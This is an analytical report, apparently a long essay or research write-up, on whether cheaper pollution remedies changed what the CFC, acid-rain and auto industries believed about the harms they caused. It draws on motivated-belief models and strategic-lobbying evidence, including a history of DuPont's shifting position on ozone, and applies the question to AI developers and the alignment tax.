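# Does cheaper safety change what an industry believes about its risks? Evidence from pollution control, and what it implies for AI

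## The question and how it could be tested

Companies whose products cause harm have often disputed the harm in public and accepted it years later. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, disputed that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. American electricity companies disputed the damage from acid rain, and carmakers disputed how much exhaust contributed to smog. All three industries gave up at least part of their resistance, and a common explanation is that the remedy had become cheap. If that is right, research that made safe artificial intelligence (AI) systems cheaper to build might also make developers more willing to admit catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale.

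The explanation is odd because the price of a remedy is no evidence about whether a danger is real. Chlorine destroys ozone just as fast whether a replacement propellant costs one dollar a kilogram or ten. In Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), the psychologist Troy Campbell writes that a proposed solution "should not influence one’s belief in the problem", but reports that it does. In one experiment, people read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy to address this. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that warming would be at least that large. When it relied on the free market, 55% did. The participants answered as individuals, and the experiment varied how politically welcome the remedy was to them, so it doesn't show that a company's managers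 change their minds when a price falls.

Price does bear on whether to act. Suppose a manager thinks a danger has probability p, that it would cost the firm H if it came about, and that a remedy costing C would remove it. Acting pays when p × H is greater than C, or in other words when p is greater than C/H. With H at $100 million and a remedy at $30 million, the manager has to think the danger more than 30% likely before paying for the remedy makes sense. At $5 million, anything above 5% will do. A manager who puts the danger at 10% throughout will therefore resist the $30 million remedy and accept the $5 million one without having changed any belief at all. (For a firm, H covers only the harm that comes back to it through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Harm that falls on strangers may not enter the sum.)

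### Belief, statement and lobbying

This report distinguishes a firm's private belief from its stated belief and its lobbying position. Its private belief is how likely and how serious its decision-makers think a danger is, as seen in internal documents and research. Its stated belief is what it tells the public about the danger. Its lobbying position is which laws and rules it supports, opposes or tries to weaken.

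A company's private beliefs, public statements and lobbying can change separately. Suppose a company sells varnish containing a solvent that may damage painters' nerves. Its managers think the damage is possible, and the company advertises that the evidence is inconclusive and lobbies against a ban. If an internal study convinces the managers that the damage is real, the company may still keep the same advertisements and lobbying. If instead its lawyers warn that flat denial will look bad in court, it may start mentioning a possible risk in its advertisements, while its managers' view and its lobbying stay the same. Or if it patents a water-based varnish that its rivals cannot make, it may start lobbying for the ban without any change in its managers' view or its advertisements. An outsider who saw only the new lobbying could easily conclude that the company had come to believe the solvent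 was dangerous.

Broockman (2012) warns in *The “Problem of Preferences”* that scholars often assume, without noticing, that historical actors' declared preferences are their genuine views. The paper studies business groups and the passage of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Work on environmental lobbying shows that much of a firm's position can be explained without reference to its beliefs. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, explains a firm's strategy by whether a policy would help or hurt it and how much regulatory pressure it perceives. In the model in *Enemy of my enemy*, a study of why firms lobby for climate regulation, rules on carbon emissions shift market share towards the firms that can adjust most cheaply, so those firms come to prefer the rules. This is strategic support, which means backing a rule because it helps the firm against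 rivals or opens a market, whatever the firm believes about the danger.

### What "cheap" can mean

Mitigation here means any measure that reduces a danger, such as a substitute chemical, a cleaner fuel, a device on a car or a safety measure for an AI system. Mitigation cost is what the measure costs the firm that must adopt it, in money, performance, delay or lost sales. The definition refers to the adopting firm because the same measure can be cheap for one firm and ruinous for another.

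Spray cans are the clearest example of a remedy that is cheap for the companies using a harmful chemical. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the alternatives to CFCs in cosmetic and household sprays cost so much less that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own changeover. The mitigation cost could be below zero for a company filling cans of hairspray, while a company making CFCs lost customers.

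A remedy can also be expensive for its users but profitable for its maker. In 1987 a team of experts convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that new chemicals to replace CFCs would cost three to five times as much. CFCs then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so the replacements would have cost roughly $4 to $9. Refrigerator manufacturers would simply have paid more, but a chemical company able to make the replacements might have gained a new market if its customers could no longer buy CFCs. This is one possible explanation for why DuPont, an American chemical company, reversed its position and supported limits on CFCs.

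Some remedies become cheap only after a law requires them. A firm that adopts a costly device alone has to raise its prices while its rivals do not. A law that binds them all removes most of that disadvantage. It also guarantees a market, which gives suppliers a reason to do the research and build the factories that bring the price down. Technology-forcing rules, which demand a result that existing technology cannot yet deliver at acceptable cost, rely on this effect. Where such a rule works, the low price is a result of the law, so it cannot be the reason firms consented to the law beforehand.

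Lastly, a remedy can be cheap but partial. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that when Sweden brought acid rain to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in the late 1960s, the common opinion on its air pollution committee was that sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys could easily solve. Tall chimneys clear the air nearby, but the wind carries the sulphur elsewhere. The committee members were government delegates rather than businessmen, and nothing suggests that the price of chimneys shaped their opinion. Still, the episode raises a possibility to look for in companies, that they acknowledge only the part of a danger that the cheap remedy covers.

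The equivalent of mitigation cost for AI is the alignment tax, which is the extra money, time or computing power needed to build a safe AI system rather than an unsafe one, along with any loss in performance. A safety measure adds to the tax if it delays a product, but could bring the tax below zero if it makes the product more useful to customers.

### The three pollutants

CFCs are stable enough near the ground to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces more ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine. Because the chlorine is not used up, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, according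 to *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Over the poles, reactions on the surface of icy clouds produce so much chlorine monoxide that 2 to 3% of the ozone can disappear in a day. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, although the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather, and it would have been larger if countries had not cut their use of these chemicals.

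Acid rain comes mostly from burning fossil fuels, which releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. These react with water and oxygen in the air to form sulphuric and nitric acid, which fall in rain, snow and fog or settle as dry particles, sometimes in another country. EPA's *What is Acid Rain?* attributes two thirds of the sulphur dioxide in the atmosphere to electric power generators. It gives normal rain a pH of about 5.6 and acid rain a pH of 4.2 to 4.4. Each whole step on the pH scale is a factor of ten, so acid rain is about 16 to 25 times as acidic. The Swedish scientist Svante Odén made the problem public in 1967, when he linked a fall in the pH of rain and lakes to Europe's growing sulphur emissions. The loss of fish from Scandinavian waters became one of its best-known effects. The cause of damage to forests was less clear. Grennfelt and colleagues call the alarms of the 1980s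 about dying trees "often exaggerated" and say that it proved difficult to establish acid deposition as the only cause. A power company that doubted the claims about forests in 1985 may therefore have been sincere.

The smog that made Los Angeles notorious consists largely of ozone, which is harmful to breathe. Cars emit nitrogen oxides and unburned or partly burned fuel, and EPA's *Ground-level Ozone Basics* describes how such gases react in sunlight to form ozone. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a free oxygen atom, which joins ordinary oxygen to make ozone. On its own, the nitric oxide would soon destroy that ozone, but the fuel vapours set off reactions that turn the nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone, so ozone accumulates. Responsibility was easier to dispute because the smog that stung people's eyes formed in the air instead of coming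 directly from tailpipes.

### Why the cause is hard to find

Science, public pressure, law and technology tend to change together, as they did with spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, and they later called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays. The industry attacked them. Boycotts and bans in Oregon and in the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor gained support while SC Johnson, a maker of household products, broke with the rest of the industry, sold sprays without CFCs and advertised against those that contained them. In 1978 federal agencies banned all non-essential uses of CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products. Within about four years, the companies had faced a new theory, angry customers, cheap alternatives already on sale and a national ban. The presence of cheap alternatives is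 therefore not enough to show that they caused any change in what the companies believed.

Causation can also run backwards. Laws prompt firms to develop remedies, as technology-forcing rules are meant to do, and remedies make laws easier to pass, because a government will hesitate to ban something that nobody can replace. A third difficulty is the choice of cases. Ozone, acid rain and vehicle exhaust are famous partly because regulation went a long way. European sulphur dioxide emissions, for instance, have fallen by 80% or more from their peak. Dangers that became cheap to fix while the industry went on denying them may have attracted fewer historians, so a study of famous successes will tend to miss them.

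### The evidence that would count

The simplest check is the order of events, since a fall in cost cannot explain a change that came before it. Andersen and colleagues report that almost every American company had moved away from CFC sprays before the federal ban of 1978, so the ban taking effect cannot have caused the change, though fear of a ban might have. Companies act on what they expect, and they often know of a cheaper remedy in their own laboratories before outsiders do, so the relevant date is when a company began to expect the lower cost or the new law.

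A stronger test compares firms that face the same science at different costs. If two companies can read the same papers in the same year and only one accepts them, the papers alone cannot explain the difference. ICI, a British chemical company, stayed sceptical even after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs. European spray-can companies questioned the science and denied that alternatives were available, although the European sprays sold in the United States had contained no CFCs since the American ban. This is evidence against the simplest form of the idea, that a cheap remedy is enough to bring acceptance, unless converting their factories at home cost far more than the price of propellant suggests. Andersen and colleagues took part in the phase-out themselves and write harshly about its opponents, so their dates and prices deserve more weight than their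 descriptions of a company's attitude.

Neither check measures private belief. The best evidence for that comes from comparing internal documents with public statements. The model for such a comparison is *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017), in which Supran and Oreskes classified 187 documents by whether they acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans. Of the documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones acknowledged it, while 12% of the company's paid opinion-style advertisements in *The New York Times* acknowledged it and 81% expressed doubt. To allow for honest uncertainty, Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts about whether the world was warming in documents up to 1990, or doubts about the human role up to 1995, the years in which the UN's climate panel reached each conclusion. The internal documents are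 generally older than the advertisements, but the same pattern appeared when they compared only the years that overlap. However the documents are classified, a memo by a company scientist is good evidence of what the firm was in a position to know, but weaker evidence of what its directors thought.

The rival explanations predict different things under each of these checks.

| What cheaper mitigation changed | Order of events | Firms with different costs | Internal documents |
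|---|---|---|---|
| Private belief | Acceptance inside the firm follows the fall in cost, with no new science in between | Low-cost firms take the danger more seriously in private | Move from doubt to acceptance |
| Stated belief only | Public admission follows the fall in cost | Low-cost firms admit the danger sooner | Same view of the danger before and after |
| Lobbying position only | Support for rules follows the fall in cost | Low-cost firms back rules that high-cost firms fight | Same view of the danger; new discussion of rivals and markets |
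| Nothing: science, law or public pressure did the work | Change follows a discovery, a law or a scandal, whatever the cost | Firms change together despite different costs | Discuss the discovery, law or scandal as the reason |

The pattern in the top row is by far the hardest to document. Researchers can trace lobbying through hearings and votes, and they can read public statements, but a change of mind among directors may leave no record, or one that surfaces decades later in a lawsuit.

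## How the cost of a remedy can change belief in a danger

The price of a remedy is not evidence about a danger, so if it changes what managers privately believe, it must do so in some other way. The best-known proposed explanation is fear. The American economists George Akerlof and William Dickens set out this idea in 1982 in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they believe.

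*Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), from the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, retells Akerlof and Dickens's example of a dangerous job. Higher wages first draw workers into the job. Anyone who thinks he may lose a hand then finds every day at work unpleasant, so some workers come to believe that the job is safe. When safety equipment later becomes available, they don't buy it, even if it would be well worth the money. Akerlof and Dickens took this as an argument for safety laws.

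The theory treats belief as something people partly choose. Nobody can simply decide that a saw is harmless, but Dickens (1986), in *Crime and Punishment Again*, argues that the process is unconscious and that people may still, in some sense, take account of the consequences of holding a belief. Economists call the result motivated belief, which is a belief held partly because it is comfortable or convenient, and not only because of the evidence.

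### A worked example

Suppose a worker faces a 10% risk of an accident that would cost him 1,000. (The numbers are made up, and the model simplifies the argument.) Fear makes him worse off by 500 times the probability he believes, so believing the true 10% is as bad for him as losing 50. He settles on a belief before safety equipment goes on sale and keeps it afterwards. The equipment costs c and removes the risk completely. He buys it only if he believes the risk is at least c/1,000, the price divided by the harm.

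He can deny the danger, in which case he feels no fear and goes without the equipment, but his real expected loss is 10% × 1,000 = 100. Or he can believe the danger is just likely enough to make him buy the equipment, since any stronger belief would only add fear. He then pays c for the equipment and suffers 500 × c/1,000 in fear, for a total loss of 1.5c. Denial leaves him better off when 1.5c is more than 100, which means any price above about 67.

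| Price of equipment | Belief needed to buy | Equipment plus fear | Expected loss under denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8% | 120 | 100 | Believes in no risk, doesn't buy |
| 60 | 6% | 90 | 100 | Believes in a 6% risk, buys |
| 20 | 2% | 30 | 100 | Believes in a 2% risk, buys |

A worker who felt no fear would buy at any price below 100. This one waits until the price falls to 67, when his estimate of the risk jumps from zero to nearly 7%. As the price falls further, his estimate declines again, because a smaller risk is enough to justify a cheaper purchase. It never reaches the true figure of 10%, and at a price of 1 he would wear the equipment while putting the risk at one in a thousand. A company that adopts a very cheap remedy may likewise have acknowledged very little of the danger.

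The later decline depends on how the model treats fear. Schwardmann (2017), in *Motivated Health Risk Denial and Preventative Health Care Investments*, builds a model in the same tradition, in which belief keeps rising as the price falls. A person faces a true risk θ of an illness that would cost her L, and she chooses a perceived risk θ̃. Prevention costs a price p plus some amount of trouble, anywhere from zero to c̄, which she learns only when the time comes to decide. It works with probability α, and s is the weight she puts on anxiety relative to what actually happens to her. If she doesn't deny the risk altogether, solving the model for her best belief gives

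θ̃ = [θ − s(c̄ + αp)/(α²L)] / (1 − s)

A higher price p lowers θ̃. In the worker's example, the true risk is 10%, the loss is 1,000 and the weight on anxiety is one half. If the remedy always works and the trouble ranges from 0 to 100, she does best to deny the risk completely at a price of 30. At a price of 10 she believes the risk is 9%, and if prevention is free she believes the true 10%.

Her belief behaves differently for two reasons. She doesn't know how much trouble prevention will be, so a more accurate belief always saves her from some mistakes. Her anxiety also depends on what she expects to happen to her, so it shrinks once she is likely to be protected, while the worker in the first example suffers from his belief whether or not he buys protection. Which model suits a company depends on whether the remedy makes the danger comfortable to think about. A manager who accepts that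 a solvent damages nerves can stop worrying about future customers once a safe substitute is on sale, but still has to accept that the firm has already hurt people.

### Why denial can outlast its cause

Both examples assume that a belief persists once formed. Dickens points out that without this assumption, the psychology would not affect what people do. They could reassure themselves while nothing could be done, then return to the truth as soon as they had a real decision to make. He thinks beliefs persist because a belief must be very general to justify someone's everyday behaviour, so it also applies on unusual occasions.

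If that's right, the price people expected when they formed the belief matters more than the price they eventually face. A worker who never expected safety equipment to exist had no reason to put up with fear, so he came to believe the risk was zero, and he will turn the equipment down even at a price of 1. A worker who expected a price of 80 will also deny the danger, and will keep denying it if the price turns out to be 40. An industry that spent decades without an affordable remedy could therefore go on doubting a danger long after such a remedy appeared, while a new firm or manager who formed a view later might quickly accept that the danger is real.

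According to Yang (2025), the longer workers in high-risk industries are exposed to danger, the more desensitised they become and the less they care about safety regulations. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, a survey of research on motivated belief, add a financial reason why beliefs persist. People who own an asset that is hard to sell, such as specialised skills or a factory, have a motive to believe that it will keep its value. That belief leads them to invest more in it, which strengthens the motive.

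How a firm comes to adopt a remedy may also matter. Dickens describes experiments in which adults told children not to play with a very attractive toy, threatening some with severe punishment and others with mild punishment. When the adults withdrew the threats several weeks later, the children who had faced the severe one were more likely to play with the toy. The usual interpretation is that the mild threat seemed too weak a reason for leaving the toy alone, so the children who had faced it persuaded themselves that the toy wasn't much good.

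Dickens turns this into a model of crime. A crime is worth v to someone who would face a penalty c with probability p₁. He is comfortable staying honest only if honesty looks better than crime by a margin d. When the penalty leaves the margin too small, he can restore it by telling himself that the crime is worth only p₁c − d. A harsher penalty raises that figure towards the true v, so he has less need to play down the crime's value and is readier to commit it when a good opportunity arises. In Dickens's example, with v at 50, p₁ at 0.1 and d at 100, 4% of people commit the crime when an opportunity arises if the penalty is 1,043, and about a third do if it is 1,500.

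By analogy, a carmaker that fits a device to avoid heavy fines has less need to persuade itself that exhaust is dangerous than one that fits the same device voluntarily, at some expense, because the fines fully explain its decision. Companies are very different from children with toys, but the analogy is a reason to be careful with cases in which the law came first, because compliance may have done little to change anyone's mind.

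### Whether workers do deny danger

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed an unusually good test of the first step, from fear to disbelief. In May 2020, Orhun, Cohn and Raymond surveyed American employees who were on furlough or working from home and had to go back to their workplaces. The survey covered more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (2024) reports that as the date of return approached, people became more optimistic about their risk of catching the virus at work and less optimistic about their risk at home.

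The employees in the survey didn't choose their return dates, so optimism can't have influenced when they went back. This matters because optimism in dangerous jobs has a simpler explanation. Chikitani, who studies how workers perceive the risk of death, points out that people in a job tend to be relatively optimistic about its hazards because that optimism led them to take it. But the survey didn't vary the price of protection, so it supports only the first half of Akerlof and Dickens's story.

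Older evidence suggests that denial has limits. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier finding that workers in more dangerous industries perceive more risk, and that those who perceive it earn higher wages. *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life* (Singleton) finds almost no correlation between perceived and actual risk of death on the job among workers without a high school diploma, and a stronger one among more educated workers for some kinds of risk. The near-zero correlation among less educated workers is consistent with underestimating the risk in dangerous jobs, as Singleton says, but a lack of information could also produce it.

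In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave people a study linking heavy caffeine consumption in women to fibrocystic disease, a breast condition that the study associated with cancer. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more likely to reject the study than women who drank little, while men's opinions of it were unrelated to how much coffee they drank. Schwardmann suggests that the women who drank a lot of coffee had more to give up if the study was right. But they also had more to fear, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a harder remedy from the effect of a bigger threat.

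Researchers who have varied the price of a remedy have usually recorded purchases instead of beliefs. Schwardmann cites field studies in which charging a small, affordable price, instead of giving the product away, reduced take-up of mosquito nets by 75% and of deworming medicine by 80%. He argues that denial makes demand more sensitive to price, because a higher price discourages people directly and also makes them more optimistic about the disease. A shortage of cash could also explain part of the drop.

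### Disliking the remedy

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) came closer to the question by varying the remedy and measuring belief. Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Three of the paper's four studies were on environmental questions and one was on crime. In one experiment, Republicans accepted a forecast of warming more often when it was paired with a free-market policy than with a regulation, while the choice of policy made no difference to Democrats. In the crime study, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, so the effect isn't limited to one party.

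The experiments were small, with samples of 120 to 188 people, according to Duke University. Even if Republicans had made up half of the largest sample, fewer than fifty would have read each version of the climate policy. With groups that small, the measured gap of 33 points between the two groups of Republicans is compatible with a true gap of about 15 to 50 points. Experiments that try to shift Americans' views on climate change usually move them very little, which is another reason to expect the true effect to be smaller than the published one. The researchers called for larger samples.

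Participants may also have reacted to the party they associated with each policy. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) ran an experiment with a national panel, interviewed four former members of Congress, and concluded that both citizens and policymakers tend to support policies from their own party. A carbon tax sounds like a Democratic policy, so Republicans who read about one may have taken the warming forecast for Democratic propaganda. In that case, their responses would show distrust of the forecast's source more than dislike of the remedy.

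In the same research, belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a climate policy, accounting for roughly 40% of the variation in support among Republicans and 15% among Democrats. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that opposition to the policy could reduce belief in climate change (solution aversion), or that people who doubt the problem could see no need for a policy. Most Republicans in their surveys believed in climate change, which limits how far disbelief could explain opposition to climate policy.

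The remedies companies face are usually expensive, which is different from being politically unwelcome. *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) explains solution aversion with an analogy about the burden of a remedy rather than its politics. A patient who needs a year of gruelling treatment may question the diagnosis and seek a second opinion, but a patient who needs only a pill may take it without further questions.

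The first patient may be rational, because checking a diagnosis is worth more when acting on it would be expensive. Likewise, a company facing a billion-dollar remedy has good reason to pay for more research than one facing a million-dollar remedy. Someone who is checking rationally should accept bad news about as readily as good news, whereas a motivated doubter goes on doubting. Bénabou and Tirole add that he often gets angry, since challenges to cherished beliefs provoke outrage in a way that mere ignorance doesn't. The second patient, who swallows the pill without becoming any surer that he is ill, is just as relevant to companies.

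People may also be more willing to believe in a danger when they feel they can afford the remedy. Americans may accept the evidence for human-caused climate change more readily if they think the economy is strong, according to research described in PsyPost's *Psychological link found between climate change denial and belief in free market* (2016). People who think the economy is strong may differ in other ways too, including their politics.

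### Threats that people can act on

The usual advice to public health campaigners is to pair a frightening warning with something people can do about the danger. The reasoning is that people accept a threat more readily if they can act on it, and otherwise deal with their fear by dismissing the message. Schwardmann draws on the health belief model, which psychologists use to explain changes in health behaviour. It predicts that people will change what they do when they feel susceptible to a serious condition, think the measure works and see few barriers, such as cost, to taking it. But the model predicts behaviour, and treats feeling at risk as one cause of that behaviour.

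Feinberg and Willer tested belief directly in 2011. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) summarises their result. Among some people, depending on their psychological disposition, dire messages reduced scepticism about climate change when they offered solutions and increased it when they did not. The 2021 paper also describes psychologists as divided over whether combining dire messages with solutions matters at all, so the result is weak support for a general rule.

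The refusal of medical tests is a more concrete example. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that doctors could not prevent at the time of the research, decline a genetic test even when it is free, accurate and anonymous. Knowing would help them plan their lives, but it would also bring dread and give them little opportunity to protect themselves. Some people at risk of HIV also refuse testing, even though HIV is treatable, so an available remedy isn't always enough to make people want to know.

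Studies of fear messages mostly vary whether people are told that a remedy exists and works, rather than its cost. Gaining an expensive remedy where there was none is different from having an expensive remedy become cheap, and only the second lowers the mitigation cost for a firm that already has an option.

### Denial inside an organisation

An employee's beliefs depend partly on what her colleagues are doing. Bénabou and Tirole analyse a group in which each member's payoff is

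R × [w × own effort + (1 − w) × average effort of the group]

where w is the weight on her own effort and R is the return on the project, which is the same for everyone. When the project is sound, carrying on benefits everybody. When it is failing, carrying on hurts the person who does so, and it may help or hurt the others.

If an employee's denial helps her colleagues, as when people persevere in a good cause, then their optimism also makes the bad news easier for her to bear. That makes it easier for her to be realistic, so denial limits itself. If denial hurts colleagues, it spreads. The more they ignore the warnings, the worse her own prospects become, and the more frightening it is for her to face the truth. Bénabou and Tirole call this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Two similar companies could end up with opposite views of the same danger, because realism can sustain itself within a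 company and so can denial.

They expect this kind of delusion mainly where members of a group share the same fate and can't easily leave, and where the bad outcome is rare but terrible. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would also fit the second condition. Their examples include the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Investigators found that NASA's managers had resisted new information and reinterpreted signs of trouble in the shuttle's design as acceptable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger inquiry, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

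Bénabou and Tirole don't discuss the price of remedies, but their reasoning can be applied to it. They argue that people's realism in a hierarchy depends most on those whose decisions affect them most, so top management's view spreads downward. An engineer who learns that a cheap valve would prevent an explosion gains little peace of mind if the directors won't buy it, so a fall in cost that only the engineers know about might change nothing. If the directors do buy the valve, the danger becomes less frightening for everyone below them, and belief could change throughout the company quite suddenly.

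### From the public to executives

Executives have more to lose from a mistaken belief than the people in these experiments. Bénabou and Tirole expect more distortion when the individual loses little by being wrong. A survey participant loses nothing by being wrong about the climate, while an executive who misjudges a danger can ruin the company, which should make executives more realistic. They have less reason to be realistic about pollution, however, because most of the damage falls on strangers.

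The evidence on money and professional roles is more relevant to executives than the evidence on party politics. In a 1995 experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, pairs of participants read the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident and predicted how the judge had ruled, with a reward for accuracy. Opponents' predictions were much further apart when participants knew which side they would represent before reading the file than when they learned it afterward. Executives are in the first position, since they know which side their company is on before they read the research on a danger. Expertise may not help much, since people who scored highest on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking were more likely than others to explain away unwelcome evidence on politically charged subjects such as climate change.

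The worker in the example is afraid of losing a hand, but an executive may live far from the factory, and it is less clear what would make believing in the danger uncomfortable for him. It might be guilt, worry about the company's future, or the loss of a flattering view of himself as someone who does useful work. Bénabou and Tirole include moral self-esteem among the motives for self-deception, and cite research on how people who behave recklessly or dishonestly convince themselves that they are doing nothing wrong. The strength of such feelings among executives is unknown. If they are weak, the cost of a remedy should have little effect on what executives privately believe, and a company that starts to support a rule after its own costs fall is more likely to be doing so for profit.

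A firm's beliefs can also change when new managers replace old ones, even if nobody changes their mind. If people who think a business is harmless are the ones who choose to run it, as Chikitani's argument about jobs would suggest, a cheap remedy could attract managers who take the danger seriously but no longer see it as a reason to stay away. The company's memos would then move from doubt to acceptance over a few years, just as they would if the old managers had been persuaded, and a reader could tell the two cases apart only by checking who wrote the memos.

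## How a substitute can turn an opponent of regulation into a supporter: DuPont and ozone

A company has a strategic reason to back a rule if it expects to gain more profit from the rule than it costs to lobby for it. The usual example is DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, which fought limits on CFCs for a decade and then supported those limits. Grey (2017) opens *Corporate Lobbying for Environmental Protection* with DuPont and suggests that firms like it back environmental rules to take market share from their rivals.

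### When a rule pays

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same refrigerant. It costs almost nothing to make, and its price is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces, so both sell 40 units at a price of 40 and earn 1,600. A rule then forces both to switch to a substitute, which costs A an extra a per unit and B an extra b. Working out the best outputs again gives A a profit of

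[(120 − 2a + b) / 3]²

A's extra cost reduces A's profit, but B's extra cost increases it. A earns more than 1,600 only if b is more than twice a. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* derives the same condition for rules on carbon emissions.

| Rule | A's extra cost | B's extra cost | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Binds both | 10 | 14 | 48 | 1,444 | 1,156 |
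| Binds both | 10 | 20 | 50 | 1,600 | 900 |
| Binds both | 10 | 50 | 60 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Binds only A | 10 | 0 | 43 | 1,111 | 1,878 |

When the switch costs firm B five times as much as firm A, A's profit rises by more than half even though its own costs also rise. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, points out that it depends on the government's power to compel rivals, because a firm that voluntarily takes on higher costs raises only its own.

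A cheaper substitute can lead A to support the rule or to oppose it, depending on whose costs fall. Suppose the switch would cost B 50 a unit and A 30. A would earn 1,344 under the rule, so it would oppose the rule. If A's chemists then cut its cost to 10, A would earn 2,500 and support the rule. But if the discovery spread and B could switch for 14, A would earn 1,444 and oppose the rule again. Kennard proves that in some cases, making the switch cheaper for the firm with the higher switching cost leads to weaker regulation, because the other firm has less reason to lobby for it. Research that lowers costs for a whole industry could therefore reduce support for a rule, although it would also reduce opposition.

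A firm may also support a rule because it expects something worse without it. Firm A would prefer no rule to one that binds both firms, at a cost of 10 to A and 14 to B. But if A's government is about to regulate alone, while B can keep selling the old product, A earns more under the rule that binds both (1,444 against 1,111). A will then lobby for a treaty it would otherwise oppose.

Both firms can gain if the rule limits output, as an illegal cartel would, instead of requiring a substitute. If the government lets each sell only 30 units of the old refrigerant, the price rises to 60 and each earns 1,800.

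Xcel Energy, an electricity company in Colorado, also went from opposing regulation to supporting it. Xcel and other local utilities opposed a 2004 ballot measure that required them to use more renewable energy. After it passed, Xcel found that the rule was much harder on competitors that had older gas plants than on Xcel itself, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter version.

### Which companies lobby for environmental rules

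Kennard tested the theory on a 2009 climate bill that would have capped American carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. She counted a firm as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and backed it in public. She estimated the bill's cost to a firm's competitors from where they were located and how heavily those areas relied on coal. When the share of competitors in high-cost areas was one standard deviation above average, a firm was about 70% more likely than the overall rate to lobby for the bill. The firm's own location made no clear difference. The study is correlational, and location is only a rough guide to a company's costs, but the result is consistent with firms caring more about their rivals' costs than their own.

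*Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024, since updated to cover 2001 to 2025) measured how much listed American companies spend on lobbying for and against climate policy. Firms whose carbon emissions were one standard deviation higher for their size spent more against it, by 42% of the average. Firms whose share of green patents was one standard deviation larger spent more in favour, by 108% of the average. Companies don't have to disclose which side they lobby on, so the researchers inferred it mainly from whether executives gave money to Republicans or Democrats. The results agreed with two independent ratings of companies' positions, but this method could still misclassify many individual firms.

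Firms that gain from a regulation may have less influence on whether it passes than firms that lose from it. Meng and Rode studied lobbying on the same 2009 bill and found that firms expecting to lose from it lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain. They estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

None of these studies measures what managers believe. A company with green patents may support climate rules because the rules would make its patents more valuable, or it may have invested in green technology because its managers already took climate change seriously. DuPont left enough of a record to trace the order in which its science, statements and lobbying changed.

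### The fight over spray cans, 1974 to 1978

When Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. These figures come from *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a detailed history of DuPont's strategy written with help from company officials. The theory rested on chemistry and calculation, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for more research, which it helped to pay for. It also warned about the cost of acting too soon, and a spokesman estimated that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

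DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if science showed that they were harmful. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) dates the promise to 1974, and the company repeated it in a *New York Times* advertisement in June 1975. Two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, calling the theory "a load of rubbish", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign document hostile to the company. The remark is hard to reconcile with Maxwell and Briscoe's description of Shapiro as a lawyer who thought public resistance to environmental laws was counterproductive.

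A company that has promised nothing can accept that its product causes harm and go on selling it. Because of its promise, DuPont could not say that CFCs were a serious threat without either closing a large business or breaking its word. Its later statements of doubt are therefore weak evidence of what its managers privately thought.

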